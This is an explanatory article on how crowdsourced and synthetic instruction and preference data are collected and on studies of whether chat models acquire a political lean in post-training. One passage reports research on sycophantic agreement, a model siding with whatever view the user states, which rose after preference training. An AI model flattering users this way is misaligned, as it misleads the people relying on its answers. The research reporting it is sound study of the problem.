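# The politics of crowdsourced instruction and preference data, and the political leaning of the models trained on them

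## How instruction and preference data train a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which developers train in two phases. They first train a model to predict text in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. They then train it to act as an assistant, using example answers to requests and judgments about which of several answers is better. In the early 2020s, most of these answers and judgments came from people, including contractors, workers doing small paid tasks on online platforms, and volunteers. Many researchers have since found that chat models tend to give left-leaning answers to political questionnaires. A popular explanation is that the people who supplied the answers and judgments lean left and passed that leaning on to the models. Whether that is right depends on how the data affect a model during training, which is easiest to see by following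 one political question through the process.

### One question, stage by stage

If someone types "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" into a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, the model continues the text instead of answering. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of a quiz question that the model follows with another quiz question, because quiz questions usually come in lists. The model might likewise follow the minimum-wage question with more exam questions, or with an opinion column for or against.

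Base models produce both left-leaning and right-leaning text. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave unfinished sentences to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a warning of disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". So the model already contains plenty of political material before any contributor (anyone who writes prompts or answers for a training dataset, or judges them) has worked on it.

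All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses instruction data, which consists of prompts paired with example answers. For the minimum-wage prompt, a contributor might write that a higher minimum raises pay for many low-paid workers, that it may cost some jobs, and that economists disagree about how many. Training then makes the model more likely to give this answer to this prompt. From many thousands of examples, most of them about cooking, code or cover letters, the model learns to answer prompts in general, with a particular tone and amount of hedging. If the contributor had instead written "Yes, everyone who works deserves a living wage", the example would also have trained the model toward a position on the minimum wage.

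In the next stage, comparison, the model writes two answers to the minimum-wage question. One starts with the earnings of cleaners and ends in cautious support, while the other starts with the costs of small shops and ends in cautious opposition. A rater, a contributor who scores or compares answers, picks the better one. She may pick it because it is clearer or better informed, or because she agrees with it, but training typically uses only her choice, not her reasons. A large collection of such choices is called preference data.

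Developers use preference data in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers by predicting what raters would prefer. The chat model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never read most of these answers. If cautious support for a higher minimum wage won more often than cautious opposition in the original comparisons, the reward model may also score similar arguments higher on topics raters were never asked about, such as rent control. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the compared pairs themselves, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

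Many recent training recipes add a stage in which a program checks the model's output, for example whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. Questions about what the government should do have no such check, so how a model answers them depends on the other stages.

The sequence of SFT, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The operation was small by later standards, with about 40 contractors writing and ranking answers, and roughly 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledged that this process mostly captured the contractors' views and their own, not "human values" in any wider sense.

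### Where the data come from

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Anthropic's early work, also from 2022, relied mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do small tasks for pay. These workers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what the developers of six model families have published. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) drew instead on more than 13,500 volunteers. Users of public chatbots also supply questions, as OpenAI's customers did for most of the InstructGPT prompts. Anthropic used votes on web forums as preference data too, first training its reward models on material that included upvotes from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

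The remaining source is AI feedback, where a language model compares the answers instead of a person, often using a written list of principles. By 2025 this had become the norm in open work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes most of the popular datasets for DPO-style training as synthetic, with a leading model choosing the better of other models' answers.

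*Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models. The general chat version used about 2.15 million prompts for SFT. Some 302,000 of these, or 14%, came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with a chatbot, and 7,132, or about 0.3%, came from OpenAssistant's volunteers. The developers replaced answers from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with answers from GPT-4.1.

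Human input is even harder to find in the preference data, which cover about 260,000 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes three groups. In 125,000 pairs, the answer from a large model is automatically "chosen" and the answer from a much smaller model is "rejected," with no judging of either. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and the last 10,000 are longer conversations built from synthetic material. With data made this way, a WildChat user could have asked the minimum-wage question, GPT-4.1 could have answered it, and the preferred answer could simply be the larger model's.

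Newer recipes go further in the same direction. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon project that fine-tuned a model on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human annotation. Its last stage, still called RLHF, takes 75,815 prompts from the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, but it does not use the crowdworkers' choices and gets all its scores from a ready-made reward model. Developers also train base models on synthetic text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of fully open models, reports generating roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of it for the text-prediction phase alone.

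Language models may also have written some of the data collected from people. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for free-text answers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Some of the others probably missed it, since the most experienced researchers reported it more often. The studies were of many kinds, and only 38% of respondents had collected data to train models, but such data is collected on the same platforms.

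Developers have also moved towards specialists such as lawyers, doctors and programmers, who can check answers that an ordinary crowdworker cannot. It is hard to tell how far this has gone. The open recipes show only traces of it, such as the college-level exam questions with answers by subject experts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The large companies disclose little. Chalkidis found limited information about how they select and train annotators, and less in recent documents than in early ones. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an Irish research lab's review of Anthropic's public summary of that model's training data, notes that the company lists neither the services it collected user data from nor the models that generated its synthetic data.

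### Where politics can enter

Here, a model has a political leaning if its answers consistently tilt towards positions that a stated test classifies as left or right. There are at least nine places where such a leaning could enter.

- Who takes part. OpenAI's 40 contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the company selected them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers.
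- Which prompts they choose. If contributors ask about the minimum wage and never about immigration, the model gets direct practice on only one of the two. Developers choose as well: the Olmo 3 team capped WildChat at 35% of its preference prompts.
- What they write, including which arguments come first and which terms they use ("undocumented" or "illegal", say).
- How they judge, when two answers are equally competent and differ in their conclusion.
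- What the guidelines tell them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Anthropic in 2022 mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which leaves more room for the worker's own views and less for the company's.
- How the developers merge disagreement. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but only one of them judged most comparisons, so one person's choice simply stood. OpenAssistant combined several people's rankings with a variant of a voting method.
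- What the developers filter out. The Olmo 3 team removed examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", among many less political filters. Models from Chinese companies had written much of that reasoning.
- What the base model already holds, from human writing on the web and now from other models' output.
- Which finished version the developers release. The Olmo 3 team chose between candidates partly on benchmark scores and partly on what it called a "vibe test", in which staff tried the models and looked for undesirable behaviour.

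Political leanings can still enter the data when AI feedback replaces human feedback. The judging model's training takes the place of the rater's background, and the prompt that tells it how to judge takes the place of the guidelines. If the judge has a leaning, it can apply that leaning to every pair in the dataset, whereas 40 contractors would sometimes have disagreed.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

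"The raters are left-wing, so the model is left-wing" sounds like one claim. It contains three, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the contributors lean a particular way politically, which can be checked by asking them. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about the politics of the data they produced. A socialist can write an example answer about sorting a list in Python without expressing any political view, and a rater of any party may follow a guideline that rewards balance.

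Another claim is that the data lean politically. To check this, researchers have to read or classify the prompts, answers and choices between answers. The data can lean even if the contributors do not, for example because users happened to ask more questions from one side, or because a politically biased model wrote the answers.

The causal claim, that the data produced the model's leaning, is by far the hardest of the three to establish. It calls for a comparison, ideally between copies of the same base model trained on different data, because the slanted examples may be too few to matter, or the base model may already have had the same slant. Tam lists three possible sources of a left lean: annotators' preferences, the text used to train the base model, and something that emerges from the post-training process itself.

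There is also evidence that reading the data is not enough to predict how it will change a model. The study of Olmo 3's preference pairs examined sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to side with whatever view the user expresses. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed up through the later reinforcement learning, even though the data looked neutral in this respect. Agreeing with users is a different trait from leaning left, and the two may not spread from data to model in the same way. Still, the result makes it risky to rule out a dataset as the cause of a model's leaning because it contains no visible slant.

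### What "left" and "right" mean in these studies

Studies measure political leaning in different ways. Many use questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with a series of statements and scores the answers on an economic and a social scale. Other researchers use political parties as the reference. Tam trained a classifier to tell Democrats from Republicans using Llama's internal state as it processed 190,491 tweets from members of Congress, so "right" in effect meant similar to what Republicans tweet.

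After post-training, Llama gave balanced answers to Tam's political prompts, but that choice made their average score slightly Republican. Most of this lean was a constant that came from the tweet collection. The largest other contribution came from a formal style, with numbered points and cited figures, which happened to be more common in the Republican tweets, so the score partly measured layout.

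A single left-right axis also combines opinions that people hold separately. Many voters want a higher minimum wage and tighter limits on abortion, and a model that took both positions could score as centrist. The same position can fall on different sides of the axis in different countries. Trade unions in Sweden and Denmark have long opposed a legal minimum wage because they prefer to set pay through collective bargaining, and a model that argued their case would probably score as right-wing on an American questionnaire.

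## Political leaning before and after post-training

Researchers can test whether post-training makes chat models lean left by putting the same questions to a base model and to the chat model its developer made from it. If the base model is neutral and the chat model leans left, post-training probably caused the difference. The main obstacle is that base models continue text instead of answering questions, so a neutral result may mean either that the model has no leaning or that the test failed to detect one.

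### OpinionQA and the crowdworkers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, supplied much of the early evidence for blaming crowdworkers. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and worked out how each of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over, had answered. They then put the questions, which they called OpinionQA, to four base models and five post-trained models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs.

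For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every answer on the list. They compared these probabilities with the shares of a group that had chosen each answer, using a measure called the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest amount of shifting that turns one set of shares into the other, where moving a share to a neighbouring answer counts as one step and moving it further counts as more. With N possible answers the largest distance is N − 1, so they defined the match between a model and a group on one question as

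match = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

and averaged it over all questions. A score of 1 means that the two agree exactly.

Suppose a question has four answers, from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("not at all"), and half of a group chose 1 and half chose 2. A model that puts all its probability on 2 is half a step from the group on average, so its score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. A model that puts everything on 4 is 2.5 steps away and scores about 0.17. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all four answers scores 0.67, both with this group and with a group of the opposite opinion, split between 3 and 4, so a model can match left and right equally well without favoring any answer.

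These are the average scores by respondents' political views, for one base model and one post-trained model from each company:

| Respondents | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (post-trained) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
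| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

Davinci matched conservatives and liberals almost equally. Text-davinci-003, a later model, matched liberals (0.721) clearly better than very conservative people (0.661). On this measure, it matched every group worse than davinci had, and the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for liberals.

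The reason is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people within real groups disagree. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no group of Democrats would. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared it with each group's most common answer, it came closest to liberals and moderates, though on religion it was closer to conservatives. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a later base model than davinci, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of post-training.

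AI21's post-trained model was an exception. Like the base models, it came closest to moderates, and its scores for the very conservative and the very liberal were nearly the same. It had shifted slightly towards liberals compared with j1-grande, though j1-grande may already have had some instruction tuning. Training a model on human feedback therefore does not automatically produce the tilt seen in OpenAI's models.

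The crowdworker hypothesis arose because OpenAI's post-trained models best matched people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious, which fitted what OpenAI had reported about its InstructGPT contractors. In a footnote, however, Santurkar and colleagues warned that they could not conclude that they had recovered the crowdworkers' views, because OpenAI had not disclosed the datasets or workers behind its production models.

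People aged 65 and over scored low with both the base models and the post-trained models. There were almost none of them among the InstructGPT contractors, but the base models had never been trained on contractors' answers, so at least some of the gap must come from the web text or the test rather than from the contractors.

Santurkar and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and colleagues (2022), who asked chat models questions written by language models and found that models trained on human feedback often gave left-leaning answers, for example on gun rights.

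### Political questionnaires for base models

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 existing political tests, including the Political Compass Test, to 24 chat models and repeated each test ten times. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. The Nolan Test placed most of the models in the centre, and Rozado could not explain why.

Rozado also tested five base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, but this is weak evidence that the lean appears only after post-training, because their scores were hard to tell apart from those produced by random answers. About 42% of the base models' replies were invalid, against 11% for the chat models, and he had to repeat a question up to ten times to get a usable answer.

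Even the base models' usable answers were hard to classify reliably. Rozado used a language model to decide which option each reply matched, and checked a sample by hand. His classifications agreed with the automatic ones 93% of the time for the chat models, but only 56% for the base models. He called the base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

Rozado added a caveat that applies to every study of this kind. A base model may absorb a left lean from web text but answer too incoherently for a questionnaire to detect it. If developers then train it on examples with no political slant, such as ones about recipes and spreadsheets, it learns to answer questions, and its political answers show the lean it already had. The base model would look neutral and the chat model left-wing, even though nothing in post-training pushed the model left.

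Rozado also suggested that annotators' instructions or prevailing cultural norms could have produced the lean without anyone intending it. Other companies' models could also have picked up the lean from ChatGPT, which was already known to lean left, because many developers trained on its output. Rozado thought it would be surprising if that explained the lean in all 24 models.

### Letting the models write

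Base models do better on tests that ask them to write text. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had base and chat models write policy recommendations for the United States and comments on public figures. He counted two-word phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, and used a language model to label the recommendations as left, centrist or right and to judge how favourably the texts described 290 politicians, judges and journalists. He also gave the models three questionnaires.

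The base models again scored in the centre on the questionnaires, but they leaned mildly left on all three measures of free text, and the chat models leaned further left on those measures. Averaged over the four methods, every base model was less slanted than the least slanted chat model. This is consistent with a left lean that begins in the base model and grows in post-training.

Rozado's phrase count works on newspapers, where it correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of 48 outlets' politics. But he noted that phrases Democrats favour, such as "health insurance" and "gun violence", may be more common in everyday English than phrases Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". If so, a base model that wrote average English would score slightly left.

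Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, repeated the exercise for Europe and gave figures for both kinds of model. A language model scored each text from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favourable), with these average results:

| What the text was about | Base, left | Base, right | Gap | Chat, left | Chat, right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | +0.09 | −0.04 | 0.13 | +0.71 | +0.15 | 0.56 |
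| Mainstream ideologies | +0.21 | −0.06 | 0.27 | +0.79 | +0.24 | 0.55 |
| Extreme ideologies | −0.18 | −0.46 | 0.28 | +0.06 | −0.77 | 0.83 |

The gap between left and right was two to four times as large in the chat models as in the base models. The chat models were more favorable to almost everything, and much more favorable to the left. They were less favorable only to the far right, and not to the mainstream right. For individual heads of government, the chat models showed hardly any gap (+0.48 for left-wing leaders and +0.36 for right-wing ones).

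Part of the growth may come from better writing. When a base model drifts off the subject, the scorer has little to judge, so the averages move towards zero and the gap narrows. It is unclear how much of the difference between 0.13 and 0.56 this explains. For Olmo 3, there is other evidence of a lean before post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that the base model's stances already pointed the same way as those of its post-trained versions.

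### Showing the base model how to answer

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found another way to get coherent answers from base models. They used a questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had filled in as candidates. They gave the model 60 questions with one politician's yes-or-no answers and had it predict that politician's answer to a further statement. After 60 examples, even a base model mostly continued with "yes" or "no". They repeated this for all the politicians and seven such statements, then compared the model's average prediction with the share of politicians who had actually answered "yes".

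One study tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and an early OLMo model before and after instruction tuning. Tuning usually had a small or moderate effect, but it sometimes reversed the direction of a model's error in predicting how many politicians agreed with a statement. For example, it moved the 70-billion-parameter Llama model far to the left on whether it is best for a child if one parent stays home full-time. About 30% of the politicians in the study agreed, while the base model predicted about 51% and the tuned model about 3%.

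On other statements, tuning shifted the answers to the right. For the statement that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures, the smaller Llama base model overestimated agreement by 12 percentage points, and the tuned version overestimated it by 32. Across all seven statements, Haller and colleagues found no consistent liberal or conservative direction in any model except GPT-3.5, which was mostly liberal and which they could test only in its finished form.

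This is the cleanest comparison of base and tuned models on the same questions, but it measures something slightly different from the other comparisons. The model first reads a politician's 60 answers, so its errors show how it fills in the views of a particular person. A user who asks a chatbot about childcare usually provides no such context. The method also failed for OLMo's base version, which answered "no" every time.

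### More neutral answers

Post-training also makes models decline to take sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. The researchers asked models, in five wordings, whether they supported the position in each post, opposed it, were neutral, or were not sure. They tested both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models.

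| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B (Alibaba) | 5.1% | 16.2% |

The increase in neutral answers appears in models from three different companies, so it is probably a common aim of post-training. At least 78% of the tuned models' answers were still not neutral. Osman and colleagues did not report whether those answers moved left or right after post-training, so their figures cannot show whether it adds a lean.

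Tam studied one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, using a classifier that scores the model's internal state. The score is higher for text that resembles Republican politicians' tweets. She gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions and compared how widely their scores were spread.

In the base version, the scores ran from −0.50 to 1.25. The lowest came from "The ACLU fights for", about the American Civil Liberties Union, and the highest from "The Heritage Foundation promotes", about a conservative think tank. The base model continued both in the organisation's own voice, as if writing its website. In the chat version, the scores ran only from −0.01 to 0.39, and the model described both organisations from the outside, then listed what they stand for. Both versions gave much the same advice in response to a sentence about cooking a steak, included as a check, and their scores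 were nearly the same.

Post-training cut the range of scores to less than a quarter of what it was in the base version, but the chat version still contained information about party politics. Tam had built the classifier on the chat version, where it could tell a random Republican tweet from a random Democratic one about 93% of the time. She also identified five internal features that respond to partisan themes, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. These features were occasionally active in the base version but never in the chat version.

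Because the classifier came from the chat version, Tam warned against reading the base version's scores as left or right. Her comparison shows that the partisan signal narrowed, but not which way it moved. The base version's text suggests that the model started out readily taking sides, though not always the same one. Besides the attack on Medicare for All, its output described Donald Trump's presidency as a disaster for the environment and federal diversity programmes as a good idea.

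### Why forced-choice and open-ended tests disagree

Tam found that a chat model gave balanced answers, while Rozado found a left lean in almost every chat model he tested. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in test format. In a forced-choice test, the model must pick one of the listed answers, while in an open-ended test it writes freely and a person or another model judges the text.

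The Political Compass Test has no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave its 62 statements to ten chat models without requiring them to choose an answer. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never picked one of the listed answers. In a sample of 100 such replies, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Most earlier researchers had therefore added instructions to make the model choose. Röttger and colleagues tried several, including one that said the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. With these instructions, GPT-3.5 usually chose an answer, but GPT-4 almost never did. When a model does choose under such instructions, the test records its answer but not that it would otherwise have avoided choosing.

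Forced choice can also make a weak tendency look strong. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer a probability of 55% on each of 20 questions. A test that records only the most likely answer will count all 20 answers as left-wing.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral to write texts, such as blog posts and opinion pieces, that took a clear stance on the same statements. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in writing, and the Mistral model did so on 23. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement, so the multiple-choice format seems to have made both models more likely to agree. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic scale went from left to right, and most of those on the social scale went from authoritarian to libertarian. The format therefore produced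 some of the economic left lean in the questionnaire results.

Small changes of wording also mattered. Asking how a model "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", could move its result further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Rozado replied that the "spinning arrow" of the paper's title kept pointing the same way, since his chat models scored left of centre on most tests and varied little between repetitions. Both models in the wording experiment also stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout and changed only in how far into it they were, so questionnaires are better evidence for the direction of a lean than for its size.

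Tam goes further and suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the question format. A model that has to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more cannot answer that there are arguments on both sides. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, using open-ended prompts and scoring declining to answer separately from leaning left or right. The unmodified chat models, GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama, often avoided political positions instead of taking left-wing ones.

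But format cannot be the whole explanation, because Rozado's chat models also leaned left in free text. More than 80% of their policy recommendations for the European Union contained left-leaning proposals. A request for recommendations leaves the wording open but still makes the model choose which policies to include, whereas Tam's unfinished sentences let the model describe a dispute without taking a side. Whether a test allows a balanced answer may matter more than whether it has fixed answer options.

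A reader of Rozado's European analysis pointed out that people on the left tell governments what to do more often than libertarians do, so asking a model for policy recommendations may itself elicit left-wing writing. Researchers could test this by also asking which laws to repeal or which taxes to cut.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2025) instead surveyed more than 10,000 Americans about the slant they perceived in the output of 24 models. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, summarise the result as a significant left lean in nearly all of them. This result is harder to attribute to forced choice, because respondents judged the models' answers rather than options the models had selected from a list. However, perceived slant depends on the reader as well as the text, and a survey of finished models cannot show when the slant arose.

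### Recent models

Most of the models in these comparisons are old. In 2026, Khetan and Khetan tested eight models, including the newer GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put each model through 20 role-played situations, such as a city's decision to shelter undocumented immigrants, and increasingly pressed it to take a position. Three language models scored the answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Two of them, Grok and Claude, were also among the eight tested models. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The other seven averaged between +25 and +39.

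However, a balanced answer scores left of zero on this scale. When the researchers scored a deliberately balanced answer as a check, it got about +16, compared with +50 for a left-wing answer and −62 for a right-wing one. This is probably partly because the scale counts "moral certainty" as a conservative trait and "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal one, so a model that weighs both sides scores further left. Claude's score of 25 is closer to that of the balanced answer, while Llama's 39 is closer to that of the left-wing one. In Tam's study, a balanced style moved the score slightly towards the Republicans, so whether this style counts as left or right depends on the measure.

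The models' answers also differed by subject. On raising the minimum wage to $25, GPT's answers were in favour, Claude's and Grok's were against, and Llama's were mixed. The answers from all eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk, and at least partly opposed teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

Osman and colleagues included a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. After excluding cases where a model contradicted itself, they found that most of their models tended to support posts by Democrats and oppose posts by Republicans. Luna's positions on American posts did not all follow party lines. It supported free speech, protection from unreasonable searches and cheaper prescription drugs, and it opposed attacks on diversity programmes, the scapegoating of immigrants and partisan accusations in general. A model that opposes partisan accusations will appear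 biased against whichever party posts more of them, so the results may partly reflect how the politicians write.

Neither study can compare the newest closed models before and after post-training, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions. The companies publish their own neutrality tests, but on finished models.

### Which part of post-training did the work

Even a perfectly matched base and chat model would show only the combined effect of all the post-training steps. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 in several rounds, each of which included supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a step that keeps the best of several answers written by the model. If the chat version leans further left than the base version, the cause could be the example answers, the comparisons between answers, the reward model that picked the best answers, or a combination. A leftward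 shift after post-training is therefore not enough to show that crowdworkers caused it, since only some of these steps involve a person's judgment.

To separate the effects of each training step, researchers have to save copies of the model during training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this by training small Llama and Qwen base models themselves. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic. These stances are on single issues and do not give an overall left-right score.

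Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances most, and the resulting stances depended on which example answers the model learned to copy. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change coming in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

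Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances little. They attributed this to the data, in which the chosen and rejected answers usually took almost the same position and differed in style. When they built pairs that took opposite positions, DPO moved the stances a long way. On climate change, though, one method related to DPO raised support by 27 points even with ordinary data, more than Alpaca had added on immigration.

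If this holds for commercial models, the people who compared answers affect a model's political leaning less than whoever wrote the example answers does. In these experiments, language models rather than crowdworkers wrote the example answers in both Alpaca and WildChat. The WildChat answers came from a chatbot that OpenAI had already trained.

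## Who writes and rates the data

People wrote the answers or made the comparisons in several influential datasets. The teams that collected this data usually published something about their contributors' age, gender and education, but almost never about their politics. Claims that raters lean left therefore rest mostly on surveys of people who use the online platforms where many raters found the work. Raters are a small, selected group, so their politics may differ from the platform's average.

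### OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI used a screening test to choose roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. As a rough cut-off, candidates had to agree with the researchers 75% of the time when flagging sensitive speech and comparing answers, and score 6 out of 7 for the answers they wrote to delicate prompts. Candidates also said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to find people who together covered a broad range of topics and groups. The final choice was subjective.

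Such a test could change the political makeup of a group. People on the left and right often disagree about what counts as offensive, so a candidate whose views on this differed from the researchers' was less likely to be hired. Nobody measured whether the test had this effect. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without the test, and its members preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened contractors did. But both groups were judging which model was more useful, and the prompts only occasionally touched on controversial subjects.

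The contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model answers at a time. They also ticked boxes to record details of each answer, such as whether it expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. They ticked these boxes too rarely for the researchers to find reliable differences between models.

OpenAI later sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. Only 17%, or about three people, were American. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not politics, religion or income. A question about Democrats and Republicans would have meant little to most of these people anyway. OpinionQA matched OpenAI's models to Americans who were liberal, educated, well paid and not religious, but education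 is the only one of those traits the survey confirms for the contractors.

Two years earlier, 21 labelers answered a similar survey for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and 60% of them lived in the United States, according to a comparison of early studies in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Respondents went from mostly American to mostly Asian between the two projects, so neither survey is a reliable guide to who rated answers for ChatGPT or later models.

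Customers also contributed to the data by writing most of the prompts. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the group towards the company's networks. They published no survey of these customers.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic tested its workers less and left more to their judgment. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record. Anthropic had tried international workers, but spot checks suggested their data was worse.

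In ordinary conversations, the workers picked the more helpful reply at each turn. In separate "red-teaming" conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. They produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

At an early stage, about 20 workers had supplied some 80% of the data. Anthropic reviewed workers' conversations, mainly for how sophisticated and varied they were, and invited the best workers to stay on as "select" workers. It did not filter them by which replies they chose. When its researchers later judged a sample of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The finished data therefore reflects the workers' preferences much more than the researchers' own.

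Anthropic surveyed 115 of its general workers and 28 select workers. It asked about gender, age, ethnicity, education, sexual orientation and disability, but the published results include nothing on politics. Of the general workers, 82% were white and 16% were 55 or older, while 68% of the select workers were white and none was over 54. The select workers supplied most of the data, so combined figures for the two groups would have misdescribed its main contributors.

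### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant's contributors, over 13,500 volunteers, worked for nothing. They used a website that split each conversation into small tasks, so a single exchange could pass through many hands. Kilcher and colleagues describe these steps:

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. This was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue, and more than 52,000 were still waiting when they released the data.
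2. Other volunteers, usually three, checked the prompt for spam and rated its quality.
3. Several people each wrote a reply in the role of the assistant. This often took some research, so it earned more points on the site's leaderboards.
4. Others labelled the replies, for example as rude, creative or hateful, and moderators reviewed anything that volunteers had flagged.
5. At least three people ranked the competing replies from best to worst.
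6. Someone wrote a follow-up in the role of the user, and the cycle began again.

The messages formed a branching tree, with a ranking wherever the assistant had more than one reply. The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks and produced about 153,000 messages in 35 languages. They ranked answers written by other people, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked answers from a model.

The organisers used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting system also known as ranked pairs, to merge the rankings. Suppose three volunteers rank three replies to the minimum-wage question: A supports an increase, B opposes one, and C misses the point. Two volunteers rank them A, B, C, and one ranks them B, A, C. The method compares each pair of replies separately. All three volunteers put both A and B above C, and two of the three put A above B.

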